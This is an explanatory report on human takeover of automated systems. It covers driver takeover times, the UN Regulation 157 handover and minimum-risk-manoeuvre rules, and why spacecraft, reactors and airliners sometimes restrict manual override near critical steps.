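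In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. Wang and Zhou calculated the time to collision by assuming both vehicles would keep their current speeds. In 78.5% of cases, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was shortest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

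This result shows that danger can still be increasing after a person has control, so a safety system that stops monitoring for collisions at the moment of handover would stop too early. It does not show that taking over made things worse. The gap was already closing, brakes need time to work, and nobody can know what the automation would have done if the driver had left it on. Wang and Zhou also found that drivers were more likely to take over when the car had let the gap close faster than their model of human braking predicted, so many of them may have been correcting a real problem.

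A gap that has begun to grow again is only one sign of recovery. A driver may brake successfully without yet knowing what is in the next lane, and steering may take longer to settle than speed. Liang and colleagues found 38 different indicators of takeover performance in the literature and no agreed standard, so researchers have no accepted point at which a driver counts as fully recovered. The indicators can also conflict. Abrupt braking, for example, scores well on time to collision because it keeps the car further from an obstacle, but it scores poorly on comfort.

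Liang and colleagues therefore recommend planning for a *takeover buffer*, the part of the time budget that remains after the first deliberate input. It corresponds roughly to the corrective-action time and margin in the earlier inequality. They subtracted typical takeover times from the budgets recommended in various studies and obtained an average buffer of 6.0 seconds, compared with an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. They also describe an experiment that tested buffers of 3 to 6 seconds, in which 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below the researchers' limit.

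On these figures, drivers make their first input less than a third of the way through an adequate time budget. But the 6-second buffer is also an average, and a driver who takes 7 seconds to respond would have less than 2 seconds left.

### The slowest drivers

Takeover times have a long tail of slow responses. Zhang and colleagues found that times varied more within groups that were slower on average, with a correlation of 0.82. So a group's average gives some idea of how slow its slowest members are likely to be.

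The older readers mentioned above took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed the lognormal curve from the earlier worked example, one in a hundred would need more than 10 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues warn that their analysis cannot show what time budget is safe. Accidents may come from extremely rare cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and averages contain very little information about these. They ask researchers to publish the time of every takeover so that others can study the distribution.

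Some drivers do not respond at all, and published average takeover times usually exclude them. Suppose 18 of 20 drivers in an experiment take over after an average of 3 seconds, and the other two hit the obstacle without reacting. The experimenters would report a takeover time of 3 seconds, although one driver in ten crashed. Anyone setting a minimum lead time needs to know both the average and the share of drivers who did not respond. Extra seconds may not help those drivers, and the car may need a way to stop by itself.

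Liang and colleagues favour adaptive time budgets, in which the car predicts how long the driver will need to take over and issues the takeover request earlier if necessary. Researchers have trained neural networks to make such predictions from measurements including the driver's posture, gaze and skin response. However, the prediction must be ready before the car issues the request, and sensor range still limits how early it can do so.

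*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes track or road tests in which two real cars reached the limits of their lane keeping. One issued a takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Both times are below the shortest average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' collection, so a request that late can help only a driver who has already noticed the problem and begun to act.

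### Minutes on a merchant ship

A ship's captain may be asleep when called to the bridge. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025) asked 47 qualified captains how long they needed to get there and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. Their estimates averaged 2.9 minutes for an emergency, with a maximum of 10 minutes, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call, with a maximum of 30 minutes.

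The captains described calls from junior officers, with no automation involved. Wróbel and colleagues used these calls as a stand-in for a future ship that sails itself and alerts a small crew when it needs help. The two cases are similar for captains, because the ship has been operating without them and they arrive knowing little.

The captains also recalled having about 10.3 minutes to respond in their most recent emergency and needing 3.2. In the most stressful one, they had 8.1 minutes and needed 3.1. Unlike the drivers with larger time budgets, they did not seem to take longer when they had more time. Wróbel and colleagues suggest that captains hurry to every call because they can't judge its urgency until they arrive.

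These times in minutes cover more than the times in seconds from the driving experiments. They include the walk to the bridge and end when the captain is ready to decide, rather than at the first control input. Someone controlling a ship remotely would already be at a console and might need less time. Wróbel and colleagues mention earlier studies that suggest a person already in the control room needs around 20 seconds or more to take over safely.

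A human colleague seems to make the handover easier, but a captain on an automated ship might have only alarms and messages. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 captains said the junior officer had briefed them effectively, while only 18 said the same of the bridge's alarms and messages.

All the ship figures are expert judgement. Nobody timed the captains, memories of an emergency can be wrong, and 47 volunteers can't represent the profession. The study supports allowing minutes for a takeover when the person is elsewhere on board, but it would be unwise to base a rule on the difference between 8 and 10 minutes.

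### How well the experiments match real driving

Only 5 of the 129 experiments pooled by Zhang and colleagues used a real car. Simulators remain common in new research. *Effects of Driving Experience and Traffic Density on the Performance of Takeover* (2026), for example, tested 51 volunteers in a simulator. People may respond less urgently when they know they cannot get hurt, so simulator times could be too long. Zhang and colleagues trust the direction of the effects, such as the delay caused by a handheld device, more than the exact number of seconds.

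Reported takeover times in real cars can be much shorter. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, averaging 1.14 seconds. Ordinary drivers may need longer, because people who supervise a test car for its manufacturer are probably watching the road.

Volunteers in a laboratory are also likely to be more alert than someone on a long drive home. Zhang and colleagues could not examine drowsiness because many studies did not record it, but some researchers have begun to test it directly. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a simulator experiment in which the seat reclined and some participants were allowed to sleep. When participants had to take over, the car raised the seat and gave them 30 seconds of increasingly insistent warnings before it stopped. That is several times as long as most experiments give drivers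 who are awake.

Participants also usually know that a takeover request will come. Gold and colleagues showed participants the takeover signal in a practice drive, and the request came within about a quarter of an hour. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers who could anticipate a request responded about half a second faster. The effect of months of uneventful automated driving could be much larger, but an afternoon's experiment can't measure it.

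The recordings Wang and Zhou collected avoid these problems because they come from everyday journeys without staged emergencies. But in 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the automation switched off. These drivers were supervising the car and often decided for themselves when to step in, so their behaviour can't show how long someone reading in a car that allows it would need to take over after an unexpected request.

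## What must a car do when it asks the driver to take over?

A car that drives itself on a motorway has to keep driving safely while it waits for its driver to respond. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out what the car must do in the meantime. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which the driver switches on to steer and control the speed within one lane for long stretches. These systems may run only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Where national law allows it, the driver may use the car's screen for something other than driving while the system is on.

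The original version, in force since 22 January 2021 according to United Nations treaty records, limited these cars to 60 km/h. Governments voted in June 2022 to raise the limit to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' record of the amendments, *UN R157* (2022). The change took effect on 4 January 2023. A car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself to reach a safer place to stop. GlobalAutoRegs also summarises four later supplements, on matters such as data recording and electromagnetic interference, without mentioning the time allowed for a handover.

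### When the car has to ask

The timing of the transition demand depends on whether the event that requires it could be known in advance. A *planned event* is known in advance, such as reaching the exit where the driver wants to leave the motorway. For a planned event, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before that point if the driver never responds.

An *unplanned event* is one the car cannot know about in advance but is very likely to happen sooner or later. The regulation's examples include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling off a lorry. The car must ask the driver to take over as soon as it detects the event. The regulation sets no minimum distance. The car must also issue a transition demand immediately after any failure that stops the system from meeting the regulation.

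In both cases, the system must keep driving after it asks the driver to take over. It may slow down, but normally it may not stop unless something is in the way. If it switched off as soon as it asked, a driver who had not yet looked up would be in sole charge of a moving car.

Drivers can also trigger the transition demand by leaving the seat for more than a second or unbuckling the seat belt. The car must continually check that someone is available to take over, using signs such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If it has found fewer than two separate signs in the last 30 seconds, it must warn the driver at once. If the driver doesn't respond suitably within 15 seconds of the warning starting, the car must issue a transition demand.

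### From the request to a standstill

The transition demand begins with a visual signal, along with a sound, a vibration or both. Within four seconds, it must become more insistent and include something the driver can feel, unless the car is already stationary. Anything unrelated to driving disappears from the car's own screens as soon as the demand starts.

While the car is asking the driver to take over, the driver can do so by grasping the steering wheel, but only if the car also confirms that they are attentive, for example by detecting that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. This is a better check than the small steering movement that many experiments count as a takeover, but it cannot show that the driver has understood the traffic. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers systems that assist a driver who remains responsible throughout, acknowledges that its monitoring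 systems can detect physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly assess whether the driver's mind is elsewhere.

If the driver does not respond, the car must begin a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the takeover demand started. The car switches on its hazard lights and brakes, aiming to decelerate at no more than 4 metres per second squared, except for very brief jolts to get the driver's attention. The driver can still take over while the car is slowing down. Once it has stopped, the system switches off, and the driver cannot use it again until they restart the car.

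The table shows how far the car travels if it keeps its speed for the full ten seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared.

| | From 60 km/h | From 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered in ten seconds | 167 m | 361 m |
| Stopping distance | 35 m | 163 m |
| Total distance | about 200 m | about 524 m |
| Time from request to standstill | 14.2 s | 19.0 s |

A car travelling at 130 km/h would therefore have to ask its driver to take over more than half a kilometre before a planned exit. Slowing down during the ten seconds after the request would shorten that distance. Gentler braking afterwards would lengthen it, since at 2 metres per second squared the stopping distance alone would be 326 metres.

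Under these rules, a car could have stopped about eight seconds before the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment resumed control. The car might travel much further if the driver falls asleep when no transition demand is in progress. If it takes the full 30 seconds to detect this, warns for 15 seconds, waits ten more and then brakes to a stop from 130 km/h, it will stop 64 seconds after the last sign that the driver was available, having travelled more than two kilometres.

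Stopping on a motorway is itself risky because other drivers may not expect a stationary car. The regulation requires the car to choose the stopping place with the lowest achievable risk, which may be the hard shoulder. A system that cannot change lanes has to stop the car in its current lane.

The only exception to the ten-second wait is a severe failure, after which the car may begin the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately and may brake harder. The failure can be in the automation, such as the loss of an electronic control unit, or in the car itself, such as brake failure or a sudden loss of tyre pressure. The loss of one sensor alone does not qualify. Manufacturers must declare in advance which failures will lead to an immediate stop, so they cannot decide after an accident that a fault was severe.

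In these cases the driver may get almost no time to take over before the car starts to brake. If the brakes are failing, for example, waiting ten seconds would only let the car travel farther before it slows down. The regulation still requires the car to aim for a safe handover, but it allows for the possibility that a badly damaged system can no longer meet the other requirements.

### Is ten seconds the right number?

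The provision that sets the ten-second wait includes no reason for the figure. Ten seconds is at least plausible, because it falls within the range recommended in the studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed. However, their review appeared five years after the regulation, so the match is not evidence of how the drafters chose the figure.

The ten-second period also applies at every speed. A driver looking up from a screen may not need more time to understand the road at 130 km/h than at 60 km/h, but the car travels more than twice as far in that time. GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the 2022 amendment lists the higher speed and new provisions for lane changes and minimum risk manoeuvres, but no new evidence about drivers.

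The car keeps driving during the ten-second wait and then begins to brake, so a driver who needs 11 seconds does not necessarily crash and can take over one second after braking starts. If ten seconds is too short, the main drawback is that some cars start to stop when their drivers were about to respond. A longer wait would make this less common, but cars would then spend longer driving in conditions they had already identified as unsuitable.

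This makes the rule depend less on the slowest drivers than the inequality in the earlier calculation did, because a late takeover now usually causes an unnecessary stop rather than a failure. Safety depends more on whether the car can drive for another ten seconds and then stop properly. This is easiest to guarantee before a planned exit and harder in sudden heavy rain, when the car's sensors may also be deteriorating.

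### When there is no time to ask

Some dangers arise too quickly for a handover. The regulation defines an *imminent collision risk* as the risk of a collision that the car cannot avoid by braking at less than 5 metres per second squared. The car must then perform an *emergency manoeuvre* without first asking the driver to take over. It brakes as hard as necessary, swerves, or does both.

Under this definition, a stationary obstacle is an imminent collision risk if it is closer than the distance the car needs to stop when braking at 5 metres per second squared. That distance is 28 metres from 60 km/h and 130 metres from 130 km/h. Assuming, as before, that full braking achieves 8 metres per second squared, the faster car can still stop if the obstacle is at least 82 metres away. It goes from 130 to 82 metres away from the obstacle in about 1.4 seconds, and few drivers who were not watching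 could take over and brake in that time.

The rules for vehicles that cut in front make the point even more clearly. If the slower vehicle keeps its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is greater than:

> relative speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

This corresponds to a car that starts braking after 0.35 seconds and then slows at 6 metres per second squared. If the other vehicle is 36 km/h (10 metres per second) slower, the result is 1.18 seconds. In the baseline condition of Zhang and colleagues' model, drivers needed almost a second longer than that just to make their first input.

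The regulation recognises that the car might not avoid every collision in conditions these tests do not cover. Even then, the system must not switch itself off, so a manufacturer cannot design it to hand control to the driver at the last moment when a collision is unavoidable.

The system continues to operate once the danger that caused an emergency manoeuvre has passed, so the manoeuvre does not necessarily lead to a handover. If the system has stopped the car, it switches on the hazard lights, and it switches them off again if the car sets off by itself.

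### Can the driver override the car at any time?

According to the regulation's introduction, the driver can always override the system. Taken literally, this conflicts with a later paragraph that allows the car to reduce or suppress the driver's input if it has "detected an imminent collision risk due to this driver input".

The numbered requirements take precedence over the introduction, because a car qualifies for approval by meeting them and the introduction only describes their purpose. A driver can therefore normally override the car, but a manufacturer may build in an exception. The exception applies only if the car has already detected the danger, the danger meets the definition of an imminent collision risk, and the driver's own action caused the danger.

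If a driver wakes up confused and steers towards a lorry in the next lane, the car may weaken or ignore that steering input. It is not allowed to use the same exception to ignore a driver who brakes for an obstacle that was already there, just because the software would have swerved. The regulation permits cars to suppress driver input in some cases but doesn't require them to, so two approved cars could respond differently to the same mistake.

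The regulation also distinguishes overriding the system from switching it off. In an override, the driver's input takes priority over the automation, but the system remains active. A driver who brakes harder than the system without holding the wheel overrides its control of the speed, while the system continues to steer and immediately issues a transition demand. If the driver is holding the wheel, the same braking switches the system off.

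During an emergency manoeuvre, the car may delay switching off until the collision risk has gone, whoever caused the risk. This exception is wider than the one for suppressing an input, but the driver can still brake harder than the system during the delay. The driver may, however, be unable to turn off the automatic braking halfway through and leave nobody in control.

Ordinary steering and accelerator inputs are less restricted. A steering movement overrides the system only if it exceeds a threshold of force and duration, so a knock to the wheel does not count. Pressing the accelerator may override the system's speed control, but not in a way that makes the system break the regulation. For severe failures, a manufacturer can use other arrangements for overriding or switching off the system if it declares them and an approved testing organisation assesses them.

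In May 2026, the United Kingdom proposed replacing "override" with "deactivate" in the introduction, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) records. This would remove the direct conflict with the paragraph on suppressed inputs. But the new sentence would still be too broad if it promised deactivation at any time, because an emergency manoeuvre can delay deactivation.

Regulation 171, which sets simpler rules for driver assistance, uses the same threshold of 5 metres per second squared for an imminent collision, but defines assistance as support that never limits the driver's ability to intervene. The driver is responsible for controlling the vehicle the whole time. An automated lane-keeping system, by contrast, has to protect a driver who may have been doing something else a moment earlier.

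Once an automated lane-keeping system switches off, it must not pass control to another function that keeps steering or controlling the speed. It may only provide some steering support that fades out as the driver gets used to steering again. Automatic emergency braking and stability control must stay available in case the danger is still growing after the handover.

### The global rules of 2026

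On 24 June 2026, governments in the UN forum that had adopted the lane-keeping regulation approved the first global rules for automated driving systems in general, including cars that need no driver. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports the vote.

There are two parallel texts, for two groups of countries. One, provisionally numbered 185, is a UN regulation like the one for lane keeping. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of 30 July 2026. It therefore cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The other is a global technical regulation, which has no direct effect on drivers or carmakers. The US road safety regulator's notice *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*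 (NHTSA, 2026) explains that each country decides through its own procedures whether to adopt all or part of it.

The new rules rely less on fixed tests than the older ones do. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*, they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, on monitoring cars in use, and on a *safety case*, a documented argument that the system is safe. NHTSA's summary of the draft includes requirements for safe interaction between the user and the system, but does not give a handover time in seconds. In the final weeks before the vote, negotiators were still amending the requirements for what happens when a system can no longer drive normally.

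A safety case could suit handovers better than a single fixed waiting time. A manufacturer could show that its cars need to wait longer at high speed, or that a particular warning wakes people faster. But an approval authority would then have to judge the quality of that evidence, which is harder than timing whether a car waited ten seconds.

The older rule, Regulation 157, may also stop applying to some lane-keeping cars. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a change that would exempt lane-keeping systems already approved under the new regulation. Manufacturers that got this approval would no longer have to meet the older rule's ten-second requirement. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) lists the proposal on the agenda for the June votes.

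## Why do some systems forbid manual override close to the critical step?

An automated lane-keeping car may suppress the driver's input only if that input caused the danger. Spacecraft operators go further and set a distance within which the crew should leave the controls alone. For SpaceX's Dragon capsules, it is about two metres from the docking port, according to a SpaceX presenter in a Dailymotion recording of the Crew-9 astronauts moving their capsule between ports on the International Space Station. The final approach takes about four minutes, and towards the end a voice on the radio announces the "crew hands off point".

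NASA's live coverage of another docking, on 17 May 2026, confirms the distance. This Dragon carried only cargo, and two astronauts, Sophie Adenot and Jack Hathaway, monitored it from a window of the station (photograph in NASA's *Look Up!*). In the transcript, FindTube's *La nave de carga Dragon de SpaceX llega a la ISS*, the station crew report that the capsule has reached two metres and call the hands-off point. The rule therefore applies to people watching from the station as well as people inside a capsule. The call does not show whether Dragon's computers can still break off the approach after that.

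The crew of Crew Dragon's 2020 test flight steered by hand only when farther from the space station. Computers carried out the whole docking, according to Scientific American's *SpaceX’s Crew Dragon Docks with Space Station*.

### When stepping in is the greater danger

A crew two metres from the port still has some time to act. In the Crew-9 recording, about half a minute passes between the hands-off call and the announcement that the station has caught the capsule. Drivers in most experiments took over in a few seconds, and pressing an abort button is easier than driving, so slow reactions probably do not fully explain the rule. SpaceX's presenter does not give a reason, but the most likely one is the risk mentioned earlier, that a late escape manoeuvre would itself cause a collision.

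Crews monitoring Europe's ATV cargo ship seem to have had no cutoff for manual override during its approach. ESA writes that they could interrupt the approach at any moment, and that the flight director on the ground could do so even if the astronauts saw nothing wrong. ESA's caption to the photograph of Alexander Gerst with his ruler says he could still have stopped the docking by hand when the ship was only a few metres away. *Impressive dress-rehearsal for Jules Verne ATV* (2008) reports that the RETREAT command worked from 11 metres away in the rehearsal before the first docking.

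A rough calculation supports ESA's account. The first ATV made its final approach at 7 centimetres per second. *ATV Separation and Departure Strategy from Uncontrolled International Space Station* (Bergez, Mongrard and colleagues) gives the ship's greatest mass as 20.2 tonnes and the normal thrust of its attitude-control thrusters as 150 newtons. With these figures, the stopping-distance formula used earlier for cars gives the following results for a ship two metres from the port.

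| Closing speed | Distance needed to stop | Time left to start the thrusters |
|---|---|---|
| 7 cm/s | 0.33 m | 24 s |
| 15 cm/s | 1.5 m | 3 s |

The crew would have plenty of time to notice a problem and act at the normal speed, but almost none at about twice that speed. The calculation ignores sideways drift and rotation, so it shows that the ship could stop, but not that it would do so without touching anything.

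ESA describes a training simulation in which the ATV drifted out of its approach corridor while Gerst was watching. The procedure called for ESCAPE, but he saw that the ship was moving at just over 0.15 metres per second, one centimetre per second too fast, and pressed ABORT instead.

However, ESA's phrase "at any moment" can't apply after the ship is captured. Bergez and colleagues describe it as catastrophic for an ATV to perform a fly-away manoeuvre while its docking probe still attaches it to the station. An escape command that was right when the ATV was a few metres away could therefore have been disastrous less than a minute later.

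NASA's human-rating standard, which sets requirements for spacecraft that carry people, requires that the crew be able to send at least three commands to an uncrewed ship manoeuvring near theirs: hold or stop, continue, and break away. The requirement gives no distance at which these commands may stop working, so designers set that boundary. Dragon's two metres and the ATV's apparent lack of a hands-off point therefore do not obviously conflict. The ships have different docking mechanisms, and an escape that is safe for one may not be safe for the other.

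### Actions that must not stop halfway

The ATV's designers blocked the crew from overriding the automation in one situation. Bergez and colleagues planned for a docking in which the station's port catches the probe on the ship's nose but cannot pull the ship in and fasten it. The station cannot turn its attitude control back on until somebody resolves the problem, and the two craft slowly rotate together. In simulations, they could be facing any direction within 110 minutes.

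Pulling the probe out with the thrusters was too risky, so the plan was to cut the ship loose with explosive charges and leave the probe in the port. The ship would then fire its thrusters to move away at 2 metres per second, drift for 21 minutes, and fire them again to change its speed by the same amount.

The second firing matters most if the ship leaves almost at right angles to the plane of the station's orbit. After only one firing, the ship would move away, swing back, and be at risk of hitting the station 45 to 50 minutes after leaving. Someone who saw the ship moving safely away and cancelled the rest of the sequence would therefore put the station in danger. In 1,000 simulated departures with both firings, the ship never came back closer than 1,330 metres, compared with the designers' minimum of 1,000 metres.

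The designers therefore put the crew's decision before the separation. The crew first had to send a command selecting the departure plan, which the ship would accept only in its "docking in progress" mode. The ship would then check its thrusters and guidance system, report that it was ready, and wait for a second command, GO. After the separation, it would block the crew's other emergency commands because they could be dangerous in that position.

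Ground controllers couldn't be responsible for starting the departure, because the station's rotation might interrupt their radio link. On average, they would have contact for only 48% of the 110 minutes, and in the worst cases for none of it. But the ship would turn during its 21-minute drift to restore radio contact, which would usually give controllers a few minutes to check its path before the second firing. The crew, unlike the controllers, had no means of calculating a new trajectory. They were therefore the least able to judge whether the sequence should continue, so the design excluded them from that decision. All five ATVs docked successfully, so no crew ever needed the departure sequence.

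IEEE 603, a standard for the safety systems of nuclear power stations, applies a similar principle to protective actions, such as shutting down the reactor or starting emergency cooling. Once a person or a machine starts such an action, it must run to completion. Returning the system to normal then requires a deliberate act by an operator.

Suppose pressure in part of a plant rises above a limit and the protection system begins to close a set of valves. A few seconds later, the pressure reading falls back below the limit. If the valves then stopped or reopened, the plant could be left partly isolated, a condition its safety analysis may not cover. Engineers can prevent this with a circuit that keeps the start signal on after its cause has gone.

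The completion rule doesn't permanently prevent operators from intervening. During the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, emergency pumps automatically started sending water into the reactor's cooling system. Within minutes, the operators reduced the flow because a misleading water level made them think the system was too full. It was actually losing water through a stuck valve, and part of the core later melted. The operators acted deliberately, so a rule against accidental interruption would not have prevented the mistake.

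### When events are too fast for people

A rocket can fail so quickly that a person has no time to understand the fault. NASA's human-rating standard therefore requires a crewed spacecraft to monitor its rocket during ascent and start an abort automatically when it detects an impending catastrophic failure. The crew and ground controllers must still be able to start an abort themselves. NASA reasons that they will probably have more data than the automatic system, which could matter if a problem develops slowly or is one the system does not monitor for.

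The standard normally requires that the crew be able to control a spacecraft's path by hand, but it makes an exception for the climb through the atmosphere, roughly the first 100,000 feet (30 kilometres). During this climb the rocket has to stay on a narrow path to avoid excessive loads and heat, and the crew usually can't work out that path without the guidance computer. A pilot steering by hand could only follow the computer's instructions, probably less accurately than the computer would.

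Space Shuttle engineers similarly divided the end of the countdown between people and machines. Thirty-one seconds before lift-off, the Shuttle's onboard computers took over the launch sequence from the computers on the ground. The main engines started 6.6 seconds before lift-off, and the onboard computers checked that they were working properly before the solid-fuel boosters ignited, which nobody could turn off once they were lit.

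Designers need to forbid manual override close to the critical step only if a late or mistaken command could make things worse. In August 1994, computers shut down the engines of the Shuttle *Endeavour* 1.9 seconds before lift-off because they had detected too high a temperature in one of the engine pumps. A controller would have had to notice the reading, decide that it was real and send a command in less time than the average driver in a simulator takes to touch the brake. Having so little time is a good reason to let a machine decide, but it does not by itself justify blocking a person's stop command, because if stopping is safe, a command that will usually come too late does no harm.

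### False alarms

A mistaken stop did little harm to the Shuttle *Columbia* in July 1999. A controller halted the countdown by hand less than a second before the main engines were due to start, because a sensor showed too much hydrogen gas in the engine compartment. Engineers concluded that the reading was false, and *Columbia* took off three days later, after another delay for bad weather. In 1994, computers had stopped *Endeavour*'s engines when they were already running, and that Shuttle took off six weeks later. Stopping about five seconds later in the countdown therefore meant a much longer delay, although *Endeavour*'s warning was real.

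People monitoring a docking also see things that look wrong for a moment. During the cargo Dragon's approach in May 2026, the capsule waited 20 metres from the port for five minutes while controllers made their final checks. When it began to move again, the station crew reported that the display showed it heading for an alignment point, when they had expected the port. Moments later, the display changed to what they expected and they withdrew the report. At 20 metres, they had time to keep watching the display, and sending the capsule away would probably have caused only a delay. At one metre, someone who reacted at once to the same slow display could have caused a collision.

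A warning can also be accurate without being a reason to stop. In her slides, *The ESA Automated Transfer Vehicle*, the ESA engineer Charlotte Beskow describes the requirement that the ATV keep all its functions after one failure and remain safe after a second. She reports that the fourth ATV lost an entire chain of propulsion equipment on its way to the station because of a faulty pressure sensor. The ship continued with its other thrusters and docked within 2 millimetres of its target, when the specification allowed 100. An astronaut who aborted the approach, believing this loss would make it fail, would have prevented a nearly perfect docking.

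Pilots use a formal limit of this kind when an airliner lands itself in thick fog. The aircraft carries enough duplicate equipment to complete the landing after a single failure. If some of that equipment fails before the aircraft descends to the *alert height*, often 100 feet (30 metres) above the runway, the pilots abandon the landing. If it fails below that height, they continue, because the remaining equipment has to work for only about ten more seconds.

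If that remaining equipment fails once in 10,000 hours (an invented figure), the chance that it fails within those ten seconds is about one in 3.6 million. Reacting to the first fault is likely to be more dangerous than continuing, since the pilot may not be able to see the runway. Below the alert height, pilots can still take over and climb away if, for example, a vehicle drives onto the runway, but they no longer treat the loss of one set of duplicate equipment as a reason to do so.

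### When is an intervention worth allowing?

The reasons for a ban can be combined in one inequality. Let p be the probability that the automation is really at fault when a person wants to intervene, where "at fault" means that it is heading for the outcome everyone wants to avoid. Intervention is worth allowing when:

> p × harm it prevents > (1 − p) × harm it causes

The left side covers the occasions when the person is right, and the right side covers the false alarms. Rearranging the inequality gives the value that p has to exceed:

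> p > harm caused ÷ (harm prevented + harm caused)

The figures in this example are invented, and harm means the probability of a crash. If nobody intervenes, the ship crashes with probability 0.9 when the automation is faulty and docks safely when the automation is working.

| | At 20 m | At 2 m |
|---|---|---|
| Crash after intervening, with a fault | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Crash after intervening, without a fault | 0.001 | 0.3 |
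| Harm prevented if there is a fault | 0.85 | 0.3 |
| Intervention pays if p is above | about 0.1% | 50% |

At 20 metres, the crew should send the ship away even if there is only a 1% chance that something is wrong. At 2 metres, they should intervene only if a fault is more likely than not, because intervening that late does as much harm when there is no fault as it does good when there is one. When there is a fault, it reduces the chance of a crash from 90% to 60%.

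Needless interventions also have harms other than crashes, such as lost time and propellant. If each intervention does a thousandth as much harm as a crash, the threshold at 20 metres rises from about 0.1% to about 0.2%, which is still low enough for the crew to be cautious.

False alarms can affect p more than the crew's skill does. Suppose one approach in 1,000 has a dangerous fault, and a warning appears in 99% of approaches with a fault and 1% of those without one. In 100,000 approaches, the warning will appear 99 times when there is a fault and 999 times when there is none, so p is only 9%.

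If the crew always intervened when the warning appeared at 20 metres, about 6 of these 1,098 approaches would end in a crash, compared with 89 if they always carried on. If the same warnings appeared at 2 metres and the crew always intervened, there would be about 359 crashes, four times as many as if they had carried on. A person who follows every warning can therefore be very useful during most of an approach and dangerous at the end of it, even though their competence hasn't changed.

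A designer can use the same comparison to choose a cut-off. The required p rises as the ship approaches, because an escape becomes less likely to work and more likely to cause damage. The cut-off belongs where the required p exceeds what people can realistically achieve. With the warning in this example, that would be where intervention starts to need a p above 9%, somewhere between 2 and 20 metres.

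A better warning lets people intervene later. To raise p to 50% in the example, the warning would have to appear in no more than about one in 1,000 fault-free approaches, instead of one in 100. A second warning that is just as reliable and fully independent of the first would raise p to about 91% when both appear, making intervention the better choice even at 2 metres. If both warnings depend on the same sensor, the second adds very little. The ruler that ATV crews held against the video screen was far less precise than the ship's lasers, but a faulty laser could not affect it.

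The crew had stronger evidence of a problem on 24 August 2019, when an uncrewed Russian Soyuz capsule approached the station. *Russian Soyuz Spacecraft Carrying Humanoid Robot Aborts Docking at Space Station* reports that the cosmonaut Alexey Ovchinin ordered the capsule to abort after several attempts with the primary and backup systems had failed. Since the capsule had not locked on to its port, p was close to 1. Early data suggested that the fault was on the station rather than the capsule, according to NASA's *Russian Spacecraft Docking Attempt No Earlier Than Monday*. The location of the fault made no difference to the decision to abort, because the docking was failing and the capsule could safely move away and try again.

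Flight controllers can also stop the ship while they find out whether a fault matters. When Boeing's Starliner approached the station with a crew on board, five of its thrusters failed. NASA reports that the astronauts flew the ship by hand at a holding point 200 metres out while engineers tested the thrusters and brought four back into use, which gave the ship enough working equipment to continue. It stopped again 10 metres from the port for a last check before it docked. Each stop gave people a chance to settle doubts while it was still fairly safe to leave, so fewer remained for the last few metres.

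The inequality is hard to apply in practice. The probability that an escape at two metres causes a crash is hard to measure, because nobody would test it on a real station. An astronaut also can't estimate p and do the arithmetic in a few seconds, so engineers have to make the comparison in advance and turn it into instructions. Beskow describes 14 volumes of agreed procedures for the ATV, which set out who would do what at every stage and how they would respond to failures. The crew had a short summary that listed possible malfunctions and the right reaction to each.

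### A ban in the procedure or a lock in the machine

Designers can enforce a cut-off by training people not to intervene or by making the machine refuse the command. Dragon's hands-off point is at least a procedure, because the crew announce it over the radio and then wait for contact. It is unclear from the broadcasts whether the software also disables any of their controls.

A procedure that forbids override leaves the controls working, so people can still act on exceptional evidence. In the invented example, a crew with two independent warnings at 2 metres would do better to break the rule. But a frightened or mistaken person can break it too, and people have to remember it under pressure. ESA quotes an ATV trainer who warns that astronauts can become complacent because failures are so unlikely, which is why crews practise handling them repeatedly.

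Physical barriers can slow people down without locking them out. The ATV's ESCAPE and ABORT buttons had screw-on covers, which Gerst, in ESA's account, calls a psychological barrier that made him ask whether he really wanted to press the button. In the simulation, he had already unscrewed both covers before he had to choose. If ABORT did not work, the crew's only instruction was to press it again.

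Covers also help against accidental commands, which no procedure can prevent. NASA's human-rating standard requires a spacecraft to tolerate at least one inadvertent operator action without a catastrophe, even if one of its systems has already failed. If designers can't make a wrong command harmless, they may have to block it at certain moments. Beskow's slides list a manual switch that inhibited the ATV's explosive charges while the ship was attached to the station.

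A lock can also block only some actions. On some Airbus airliners, once the autopilot enters its landing mode close to the ground, the knobs that normally select a new heading or altitude have no effect. This lock prevents adjustments that make little sense so close to the runway, but the pilots can still disconnect the autopilot or abandon the landing, either of which they might urgently need to do.

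The disadvantage of any lock is that it depends on the machine detecting the right moment to apply it. A person who hears "two metres" while the port is plainly still far away can question the call, but a lock that relies on a faulty distance sensor might block an escape at 20 metres, when escaping is still safe and worth attempting. The ATV's departure plan was less exposed to this problem because its lock began when the explosive charges fired, which left no doubt about whether the ship had separated.

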